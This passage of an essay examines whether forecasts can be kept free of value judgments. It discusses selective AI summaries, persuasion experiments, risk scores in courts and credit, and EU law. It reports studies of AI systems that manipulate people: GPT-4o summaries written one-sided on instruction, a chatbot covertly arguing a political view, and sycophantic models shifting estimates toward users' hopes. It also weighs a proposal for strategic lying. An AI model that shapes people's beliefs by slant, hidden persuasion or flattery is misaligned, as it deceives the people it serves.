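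In the example, this gives the adviser a reason to choose a word without thinking about regulation, but she still needs a measure of accuracy. "Low" is better by squared error, with an extra expected loss of 0.032 against 0.048 for "medium", while "medium" is better by log loss, at 0.100 against 0.128 for "low". Her choice of word therefore still depends on the stakes, through the choice of scoring rule.

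Blessenohl and Sarikaya also admit that their proposal seems to require lying when a lie would make the official's beliefs more accurate. If he halves every number he hears, an adviser whose estimate is 28 percent should tell him 56 percent. That might be tolerable between two people who know each other. But a machine that followed this rule would choose its words for their effect on the listener, and nobody could check its statements by taking them at face value.

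### Stating the uncertainty in full

The philosopher Gregor Betz replied to arguments of this kind in 2013. He agreed that scientists who have to give plain answers on incomplete evidence can't avoid arbitrary choices, but denied that they have to give plain answers. They can report a range, run several models and publish all the results, or make a conditional statement, such as "if we accept this rate of error, we find that the pollutant is toxic". If that is still too uncertain, they can weaken the claim until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns. They can even say that they don't know.

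Betz's example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding and recommends a different kind of statement for each, from an admission that a process is poorly understood to a full probability distribution.

Douglas had anticipated this reply with a version of Rudner's rejoinder: a scientist who considers her estimate of uncertainty accurate enough has judged that the remaining error doesn't matter. Betz answered that some hedged statements are so weak that no practical doubt about them remains. That seems right, but an official can't do much with a statement as weak as "It is possible that this pollutant is toxic," which is safe to say of almost any pollutant.

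Betz has a good case against Steele's example. The adviser faced a difficulty only because she had to choose between two words, and it largely goes away if she may say "28 percent" or "between 15 and 40 percent, depending on the model". Rounding is even harder to justify when software, rather than a person, reports the prediction.

Betz's solution works less well for Dan, who would receive 1,200 probabilities, each with a range and a list of assumptions. If he reads only the first page, his selection is made by whoever decided the order, or by a chatbot if he asks one to summarise the rest. A complete report therefore still involves a selection, but one that people are less likely to notice. Betz accepted that people might ignore advice this careful, but he treated that as separate from whether value-free advice is possible. The two questions are hard to separate when designing a machine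 to help people decide. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk describes government committees facing the same trade-off between staying neutral and being useful.

Betz also imagined a frank scientist who tells policymakers what could follow from each option "which you've identified". The philosophers Cristian Larroulet Philippi and Ahmad Elabbar dispute the assumption that policymakers have already identified the options, in a talk whose abstract appears in Cox (2025), *University of Sydney Philosophy Seminar Series, Cristian Larroulet Philippi*. They argue that in Jeffrey's picture, scientists attach probabilities to hypotheses that policymakers have already specified. In a large assessment, such as a climate report, scientists also help decide which policies, states of the world and outcomes deserve attention, and sometimes they even supply the utilities. Larroulet Philippi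 and Elabbar think nobody can do this work without value judgments. Even if scientists report the probabilities honestly, a climate report that compares carbon taxes with subsidies and never mentions eating less meat will leave its readers choosing between taxes and subsidies.

### Leaving out half of the truth

Leaving out true information can greatly change someone's forecast. Suppose there are ten true reports about a new business, five encouraging and five discouraging. An encouraging report is twice as likely to appear if the business will succeed as if it will fail, and a discouraging one is twice as likely if it will fail. An investor who starts at 50 percent and reads all ten should stay at 50 percent. If an assistant shows her only three encouraging reports and she takes them for a random sample, the odds of success double three times, from 1 to 1 up to 8 to 1, and she ends at 89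 percent. Every report she read was true and her arithmetic was correct, but she was wrong about how the assistant chose the reports.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar on 2,004 American adults. Each person saw a page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had a 100-word summary by the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary contained only information already on the page.

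People who read a benefits summary rated the product 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale from bad to good than people who saw no summary, and people who read a harms summary rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. These effects are modest, but the summary took seconds to read and the same page included the other side of the argument. Harms summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while benefits summaries had no clear effect on either. A harms summary shifted attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle.

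This mainly tests selection, and imperfectly, because some of the pages contained factual errors, which the researchers corrected afterwards. It also shows only what happens when someone asks for a one-sided summary. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) studied summaries that nobody had asked to be one-sided. They had four language models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and used another model to classify each text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the original text's in 21.86 percent of cases. Reviews most often went from positive to neutral, and interviews moved between negative and neutral in both directions.

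The models were small or are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, and Alessa and colleagues did not test whether the changes affected readers. It is also hard to correct one slant without adding another. For example, one of their remedies makes the model less likely to use negative words, which helps when summaries are too negative but could make the summary of a justly furious review too mild.

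### Open argument and hidden argument

Most recent experiments on AI persuasion test arguments rather than the wording of forecasts. The largest effects come from conversations in which the AI has instructions to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, in text conversations about British policy that typically lasted 14 minutes. Relative to a non-political chat, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

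Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to volume. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which partners were making things up. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

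None of this isolates the effect of framing or of selecting among true statements, because the AI could also make false statements. But it suggests why selection by a machine could be powerful. Someone who hears 37 facts in 15 minutes may well feel she has heard everything, even if all 37 support the same side.

So far, chatbots have changed people's views much less by arguing covertly than by arguing openly. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks of this, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved by about 1 percentage point, which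 could easily have been chance. A fuller three-question measure showed a very small effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, followed by a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, which moved support by 21 points.

The chatbot seldom made the hidden argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Those who did typically saw 54 words on it in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received at least one hidden argument, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased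 and were less willing to recommend it.

This is reassuring about a company that wants to spread its politics through recipes and travel plans, but less so about forecasts, because Dan is about to decide on his operation, so the subject always comes up and he is paying attention. An earlier part of the same project is closer to his situation. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to give either a balanced account of its advantages and disadvantages or a more positive one. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is nearly a test of selection, although a chatbot with those instructions could argue for social media as well as leave out its disadvantages.

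### Changing the estimate to suit the user

Choosing which predictions to report and how to word them does not change their probabilities. A model may change those too if its training rewarded answers people liked. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with what a user seems to think or want.

A user's belief can be evidence, so a model is sometimes right to change its estimate when she states it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's view by more than the evidence justifies. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that a damp wall has structural damage, and the owner says she thinks there is damage. If people like her are right 60 percent of the time, both when there is damage and when there isn't, her opinion should multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise the estimate to 39 percent.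 Raising it to 55 percent would be sycophantic. If she says only that she hopes the wall is sound, the estimate should normally stay at 30 percent.

*BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring this by asking a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, then with the user's own, and comparing the odds. If the same opinion shifts the odds more when it is the user's, the model is probably responding to something besides evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that in similar earlier research, models shifted too far towards users' beliefs. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites other studies which found that sycophantic answers make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, and can change people's moral decisions even when the answers are presented as neutral reasoning.

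An ordinary calibration check can miss predictions that are skewed toward users' hopes or fears, just as it can miss a difference in risk between smokers and other patients. Suppose a model tells hopeful investors that projects with a 30 percent chance of success have a 40 percent chance, and tells worried investors the same about projects with a 50 percent chance. If there are equally many of each, 40 percent of the projects it rates at 40 percent succeed, so the model looks calibrated. A multicalibration check would detect the errors if the developer included hopeful and worried users among the groups checked.

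Shading a forecast toward the user's hopes clearly fails the test for hidden value judgments, but stopping it wouldn't solve the rest of the problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that sycophancy about facts, excessive praise for a user's work and excessive agreement with the user's moral views may have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others. A model could learn to give every investor the same 30 percent forecast and still tell those who seem hopeful only about the encouraging reports.

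### Rules for reporting

Framing is the easier problem to reduce because there are usually only a few equivalent ways to describe a forecast. A program can state that, of 600 people, 200 will live and 400 will die, so the reader doesn't have to work out either number. It can also add up the results of separate choices, as Tversky and Kahneman did for their second group. Providing extra information is less dependable, since most of the language models were still sensitive to wording even with the cards. Students in the same study who opened more cards showed no clear framing effect, but they chose how many to open, so this may be because more careful students opened more.

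When choosing which predictions to report, no list of alternatives is ever complete. *On elephants and octopuses* discusses a proposal to give policymakers several reports, each written from a different set of values, such as health or taking part in social life, and let them decide which matters most. Dan might get a page from a surgeon, one from a physiotherapist and one from a patient who decided against the operation. This makes the values easier to see than a single report would, but someone still has to choose those three people, and giving Dan thirty pages instead would again leave him with too much to sort through.

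The user could also set the reporting rule. Dan could ask to hear about every outcome whose probability, multiplied by how bad he considers it, is above 0.1. A 2 percent chance of paralysis, which he rates at 50, scores 1 and is reported. A 30 percent chance of a small scar, which he rates at 0.1, scores 0.03 and is left out. The machine still selects what to report, but it uses Dan's values to do so. However, he has to rate outcomes he may never have heard of. If the software supplies default ratings, most patients will probably keep them, and those ratings were chosen by its developers.

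Independent testers can help enforce such rules. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot tells people, so outsiders can send the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. They could also vary what the imaginary user hopes to hear, which would catch estimates that follow the user's wishes but not an omission that is the same for everyone. Limiting the length of answers might weaken open persuasion, as it did when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, but it also leaves room for fewer facts, so the choice among them matters more.

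The strictest rule is to have the machine answer only fixed questions, preferably with a number. The person asking then chooses which predictions are reported, and the machine has little room for framing or argument. This suits a weather service or a bank that has asked the same thing for years, but it works much less well for a frightened patient, who may not know what to ask. Blessenohl and Sarikaya mention someone who has just been bitten by a snake and asks a biologist whether it is poisonous. Strictly, poisonous animals are harmful to eat, while venomous ones inject their poison. A system that answered only the literal question could truthfully say no even if the snake was venomous.

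## How people and institutions act on risk scores

Many American courts already receive forecasts in the strictest form, as a single number for a fixed question. COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate his risk of reoffending from one to ten. The judge is supposed to decide everything else in sentencing, including how bad another crime would be and how bad it is to lock up someone who would not have committed one. This is a fair test of whether prediction can be separated from value judgment, because the program gives the judge only a score, without arguments or variable wording.

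Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report rated him high risk on all three COMPAS scales, which cover pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, which together suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis's two sentences included six years of confinement.

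The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) allows judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, within limits. The court rejected Loomis's argument that using the score had violated his right to due process. A score may help a judge decide whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor or determine whether that person goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a score must warn that Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, keeps its formula secret, that nobody has yet validated the program on people in Wisconsin, that it identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether it treats minorities fairly.

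The court justified these limits with a version of the division of labour. COMPAS forecasts reoffending, but a sentence also has to punish, deter and rehabilitate, and a forecast has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves. But the limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides, partly because of a score, that a man can't live safely in the community has largely decided to send him to prison. The trial judge said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, but judges probably can't tell whether a score changed their decision.

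### Equal scores and unequal errors

In May 2016, two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 people from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both claims, finding that the scores were roughly calibrated for each group but that the error rates differed between them.

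Suppose a program gives every defendant a score of 0.2 or 0.6, and a court detains everyone who scores above 0.5. There are two groups of 100 defendants. The *base rate*, the share who will reoffend if released, is 50 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6 (detained) | 75 people: 45 would reoffend, 30 would not | 25 people: 15 would, 10 would not |
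| Score 0.2 (released) | 25 people: 5 would, 20 would not | 75 people: 15 would, 60 would not |
| False-positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False-negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 60 percent of the people who score 0.6 would reoffend, as would 20 percent of those who score 0.2. But among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group are about four times as likely to be locked up as those in the second.

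Chouldechova derives a formula that connects these figures:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false-negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates of reoffending, but the same share of flagged people in each group would reoffend, then at least one of the error rates has to differ between the groups. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants, while 60 percent of the people flagged in each group would reoffend.

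The conflict remains without a cutoff. In the example, people who would not reoffend have an average score of 0.44 in the first group and 0.26 in the second, while people who would reoffend average 0.56 and 0.40. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that a score calibrated within each group can make both pairs of averages equal only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. They also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to risk estimates made by people.

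*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica built its Broward County dataset. The mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but had little effect on the error rates. If reoffending means being arrested again, policing may explain part of the gap between the base rates.

A court could make the false-positive rates equal by treating the groups differently. It would have to release about 57 of the 75 people who scored 0.6 to bring the first group's rate down to 14 percent. It would then detain 7 harmless people instead of 30, but 39 people who would reoffend would go free instead of 5. It could also treat two defendants with the same 60 percent risk differently because they belong to different groups. Deciding whether to do this requires weighing liberty, crime and equality, and a better forecast of each defendant's behaviour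 would not settle the decision unless the forecast were nearly perfect.

The choice of cutoff is also a value judgment. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to detain someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend. Under the threshold rule that Carla and Dan used, a court should detain people whose risk is above 28 percent on the lowest estimate, or above 6 percent on the highest. The court would detain the same people as before with a 28 percent cutoff, but a 6 percent cutoff would lead it to detain everybody, and the false-positive rates would be equal at 100 percent.

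The scores can still be free of value judgments. A defendant's 60 percent risk would stay at 60 percent even if the court came to care more about wrongful detention. A developer could try to equalise the errors by changing the scores, such as by reporting 40 percent for some people in the first group when the evidence supports 60 percent, but those scores would fail the test for hidden value judgments, and judges would be making the trade-off without knowing it. Anyone who wants to keep prediction separate from value judgment should prefer to argue openly about the cutoffs.

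### What changes when someone sees a score

Suppose a judge normally detains defendants only if she thinks their risk of reoffending is above 50 percent. She puts one defendant's risk at 40 percent, but detains him after seeing his risk score. The score may have led her to raise her estimate to 55 percent, which is how the division of labour is supposed to work. Or she may still put the risk at 40 percent, but seeing a number for it has made crime seem more important compared with liberty, and her threshold has dropped to 35 percent. Or she may defer to the program, detaining him because she takes the score as an instruction, although by her own estimate and values he should go free. Court records would show the same detention in each case.

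Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to distinguish a risk score's effect on people's beliefs about risk from its effect on the weight they give risk when deciding. They recruited 2,140 Americans online, who considered either criminal defendants awaiting trial or poor applicants for government home-improvement loans. Some participants decided whether to detain or release a defendant, or whether to approve or reject a loan. Others estimated the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested, or that the applicant would default. Half of each group saw an algorithm's estimate, given as a percentage without a recommendation. Asking one person for both a forecast and a decision would have drawn attention to risk, so the researchers used the forecasters' average estimate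 for each case as a measure of what the decision-makers believed.

Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the forecasters more accurate in both settings. For loans, it also lowered their average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Green and Chen calculated that if the algorithm had changed only these estimates, the rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2 to 14.9 percent. When they simulated how people actually made decisions, it rose to 23.2 percent. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, an applicant's chance of rejection was 8.7 percent if the person deciding had not seen the algorithm's estimate and 18.8 percent if they had.

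Seeing the algorithm's estimate made participants' decisions about defendants depend more strongly on risk. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, the chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points, and at 60 percent it rose by 8.7 points. Green and Chen estimate that this change reduced detention overall but widened the detention gap between Black and White defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The participants did not seem to notice the change, and those who had seen the estimates expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. If judges are like them, a judge's assurance that a score made no difference is weak evidence that it didn't.

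The loan result depends on the assumption that decision-makers believed what the forecasters believed. Forecasters earned a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy, so they had more reason to pay attention to the algorithm. If decision-makers partly ignored it, they would have kept rejecting applicants at the old rate while the measured risk fell, which would have looked like greater caution. The applicants whose estimated risk fell most also tended to do better in the decisions, so decision-makers did not ignore the algorithm completely, but the true change in weights may be smaller than the reported 8.3 points. The participants were also members of the public who spent about 20 minutes on imaginary cases, with no career or electorate to think about.

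### The cost of overruling a machine

A recommendation can change an official's decision even when it gives her no new information, because she has her career to think about. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it by going against a recommendation. For example, when a man commits a publicized crime after his release, the judge may suffer more if the program had advised against releasing him than if it had recommended release.

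Suppose a judge considers it equally bad to detain someone harmless and to release someone who reoffends. She gives each error a weight of 1, so she detains a defendant when she estimates the chance of reoffending at more than 50 percent. Suppose also that she adds 1 to the weight of an error if she made it by overruling the program. If the program recommends detention, a mistaken release has a weight of 2, and her threshold for detention falls to 1 / (1 + 2), or 33 percent. If it recommends release, a mistaken detention has a weight of 2, and her threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 1), or 67 percent. She therefore follows the recommendation whenever her estimate is between 33 and 67 percent, even after the estimate takes into account everything she can learn from the recommendation about the defendant's risk.

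The judge's view of crime and liberty hasn't changed, but she now also considers the blame she would face for overruling a machine. Most people would not want that to influence a sentence. In this model, deference is therefore a change in the weight she gives to her own position.

Kentucky offers a rare chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the forecast behind it. According to a Minneapolis Fed summary of the research, the state's points system from March 2011 classed defendants with 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges could see these levels. In June 2011, a new policy recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The formula stayed the same, so judges received a recommendation but not a better forecast.

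Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, as a control group. Decisions not to demand money rose by 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk cases. The forecasts might have caused some of this increase, because the policy also required judges to consider them, and some judges might not have done so before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. With the other 20 percent accounted for, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

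As a further check, Albright looked at people on minor charges with no past convictions, no missed court dates and no other risk factors. Any judge could see without a score that they were low risk. The rate of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, which is hard to explain by a change in judges' beliefs about risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, because its designers would share the blame if a released defendant caused trouble. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. In that case, the values still came from people, namely those who wrote the policy. Many would consider this an improvement, since a public rule that treats 13 points as moderate is easier to challenge than the private thresholds of dozens of judges. That advantage would be lost if a software company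 had chosen the cutoff without telling anyone.

### Officials who ignore the score

People do not always defer to risk scores, however. In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, mainly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and to permit longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just above and just below the cutoffs, who should be alike in most other respects. Nonviolent offenders just inside the low-risk category were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

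Overall, the scores did not change how many nonviolent offenders Virginia locked up, and there was no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have traditionally considered them less to blame. The scores raised the chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points for defendants under 23, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

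These judges appear to have acted on values of their own. In the version published five years later, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures from the recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They also calculate that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. How good the results would have been therefore depends on how much it matters to spare young people longer sentences.

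The discretion that protected young defendants also favored White defendants over Black ones. In the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to a White defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. It is much harder to see how a judge could publicly defend this disparity than a value judgment about youth.

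Virginia's risk score policy for sex offenders only authorised longer sentences, but their sentences became shorter on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for holding someone who would not have. A low score may have protected judges politically, allowing them to be as lenient as they already wanted to be. Stevenson and Doleac offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, though it fits Albright's results from Kentucky.

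Researchers who assume that judges care only about risk can mistake a value judgment for a bad forecast. Suppose a judge jails a man of 40 with a 35 percent risk and releases a man of 20 with a 50 percent risk. She may know both figures and think that a 20-year-old deserves another chance, but a researcher who assumes she was trying to prevent as much crime as possible will conclude that she misjudged which man was riskier. Her choices alone don't separate what she believes from what she wants, and the same difficulty arose in Savage's theory.

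The assumption is more reasonable when the law limits what a judge may consider. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail decisions, for which the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most overruled it no better than at random. If some of these judges were showing mercy for other reasons, they failed by the law's standard even if they forecast well, because the legislature had told them to leave those reasons aside.

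More recently, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The workers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. This is sensible for a worker whose own estimate is far from her threshold for intervening, because a middling score is unlikely to change what she should do. But middling scores could matter most to a worker whose threshold is near the middle of the range.

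McLaughlin and Spiess propose that a program give no recommendation in the cases where the better action is least certain. In their model, withholding a recommendation loses some information but also removes the penalty for overruling it, so the judge returns to her normal threshold of 50 percent and uses what she has learned in the courtroom. If officials already ignore middling scores, withholding them would lose very little. Someone still has to decide how uncertain a case must be before the program withholds its recommendation, and in the model that depends on how bad the designer considers each kind of mistake.

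The Virginia and Kentucky systems were simple points scores that judges read off a form. A language model that can explain and discuss its recommendations may get more deference. In Anthropic's study, for example, the expert analysts nearly always chose the outcome measure that their AI agent favoured. Choosing a measure for an analysis is very different from sending someone to prison, but the analysts had less reason than judges to see their choice as a value judgment, and people seem most likely to leave a value judgment to a system when they don't recognise it as one.

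### Whose threshold is it?

In medicine, the patient usually has the best claim to set the threshold. But many diagnostic programs have a built-in threshold, marking a scan as suspicious rather than clear at a probability that is the same for everyone. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, consider this ethically problematic because patients differ in how they feel about false positives and false negatives.

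Suppose a program flags a lump in the lung whenever the chance of cancer is above 10 percent. Dan would want a biopsy only if the chance were above 20 percent. His lump has a 15 percent chance of being cancer, so the program flags it even though, by his own values, he should leave it alone. Grace considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so she should have a biopsy if the chance is above 5 percent. Her lump has an 8 percent chance, but the program marks her scan as clear and nobody asks her what she wants. The error in Grace's case is harder to catch, because a flag at least prompts someone to discuss the biopsy with the patient.

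Birch and colleagues want clinicians to find out what their patients care about. Stanford HAI, where Creel was a fellow, summarises their answer as putting the patient's values first. A doctor could compare the probability with what the patient tells her, or a hospital could set the program's cutoff separately for each patient. Either way, the program has to produce a calibrated probability and somebody has to pass it on, so the proposal supports the division of labour between prediction and value judgment. Birch and colleagues object to programs that combine a forecast with a threshold and report only the result.

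In practice, the radiologist who reads the scan may never meet the patient, and patients who have never thought about biopsies may be swayed by the doctor's wording or by a default. If the doctor fears a lawsuit for ignoring a flag, she may also press Dan to have the biopsy even after he has explained why he would rather not, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model would predict.

The person a forecast describes cannot always set the threshold either. Dan bears nearly all the consequences of leaving a lump alone, but a defendant who set the threshold for his own detention would put it at 100 percent, and other people would bear the consequences. A bank and a loan applicant also want different thresholds. In such cases, whose values should count is a political question, and courts in Europe have answered part of it.

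### When the law treats a forecast as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the estimates to banks. It does not grant or refuse loans, so it could say that it only predicts and the banks decide. This distinction matters under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that seriously affects them. If a score is only a forecast, Article 22 doesn't apply to the company that produces it.

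The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). The law firm TLT explains that the court relied on the finding that a bank would refuse a loan "in almost all cases" where the applicant had a poor score. The CJEU then sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits such scoring.

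So the same score can be a forecast in one place and a decision in another. Suppose one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, and another looks into their circumstances and rejects 55. SCHUFA's calculation would very probably count as a decision about the first bank's applicants, but perhaps not about the second's. This seems a fair way to assign responsibility. Otherwise the first bank could say the score came from SCHUFA, SCHUFA could say the refusal came from the bank, and neither would have to explain the outcome to applicants.

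The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the judge's stated reasons to determine whether the score had decided one man's case, while the CJEU looked at what banks usually do with a score. The CJEU's approach is harder to satisfy by merely stating that a score was not decisive. It also does not depend on officials knowing how much a score influenced them, which Green and Chen's participants apparently did not know.

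But even a very strong connection between scores and decisions does not show who made the value judgments. One bank might reject everyone with a poor score because its staff never question the scores. Another might do the same because its directors carefully worked out how many defaults they could accept and set the cutoff to match. At the second bank, the division of labour works as intended, with the model estimating the probability and people choosing the threshold. The CJEU's test treats the two banks alike. It protects applicants from decisions that nobody will account for, but it does not ensure that people make the value judgments.

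The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on *high-risk* systems, including many used in credit, employment, education and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. A program that only organises files or does some other narrow preparatory task could qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate them or predict their behaviour. A company that sells credit or recidivism scores therefore can't avoid the duties on the grounds that someone else makes the decision.

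Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse the output.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk under Article 6, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In early July 2026, Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement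 had delayed a vote by EU legislators on a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

Article 14 mainly targets deference to AI systems, and the evidence on whether it will work is mixed. Virginia's judges could overrule the guidelines and often did. Kentucky's judges were equally free to do so, but a recommendation changed many of their decisions even when it gave them no information. The right to overrule a machine is less useful to someone who expects to be blamed for overruling it, so an employer who wants real oversight would have to protect staff whose reasonable overrides turn out badly.

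A change in how much weight officials give to risk is harder to guard against. An official who has come to care more about risk since she started seeing scores will agree with the program more often and see no reason to overrule it. Counting overrides would not reveal the change, because a good program and a sensible official would also produce few overrides. A court or a bank could look for it by repeating Green and Chen's experiment on its own staff, with some estimating risks and others deciding the same cases, both with and without the scores.

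## Predictions that change what they predict

A lender that sees a poor credit score may still offer the loan, but at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce *performative predictions*, which change the probability of what they predict. Most theories of prediction leave them out. The case for giving everybody the same forecast has so far assumed that forecasts don't affect what they predict, just as Ana and Ben's forecast can't affect whether it rains.

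The idea is much older than machine learning. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for a false belief that makes itself come true. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing. A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) mentions an epidemic forecast that looks wrong later, largely because it frightened officials into acting.

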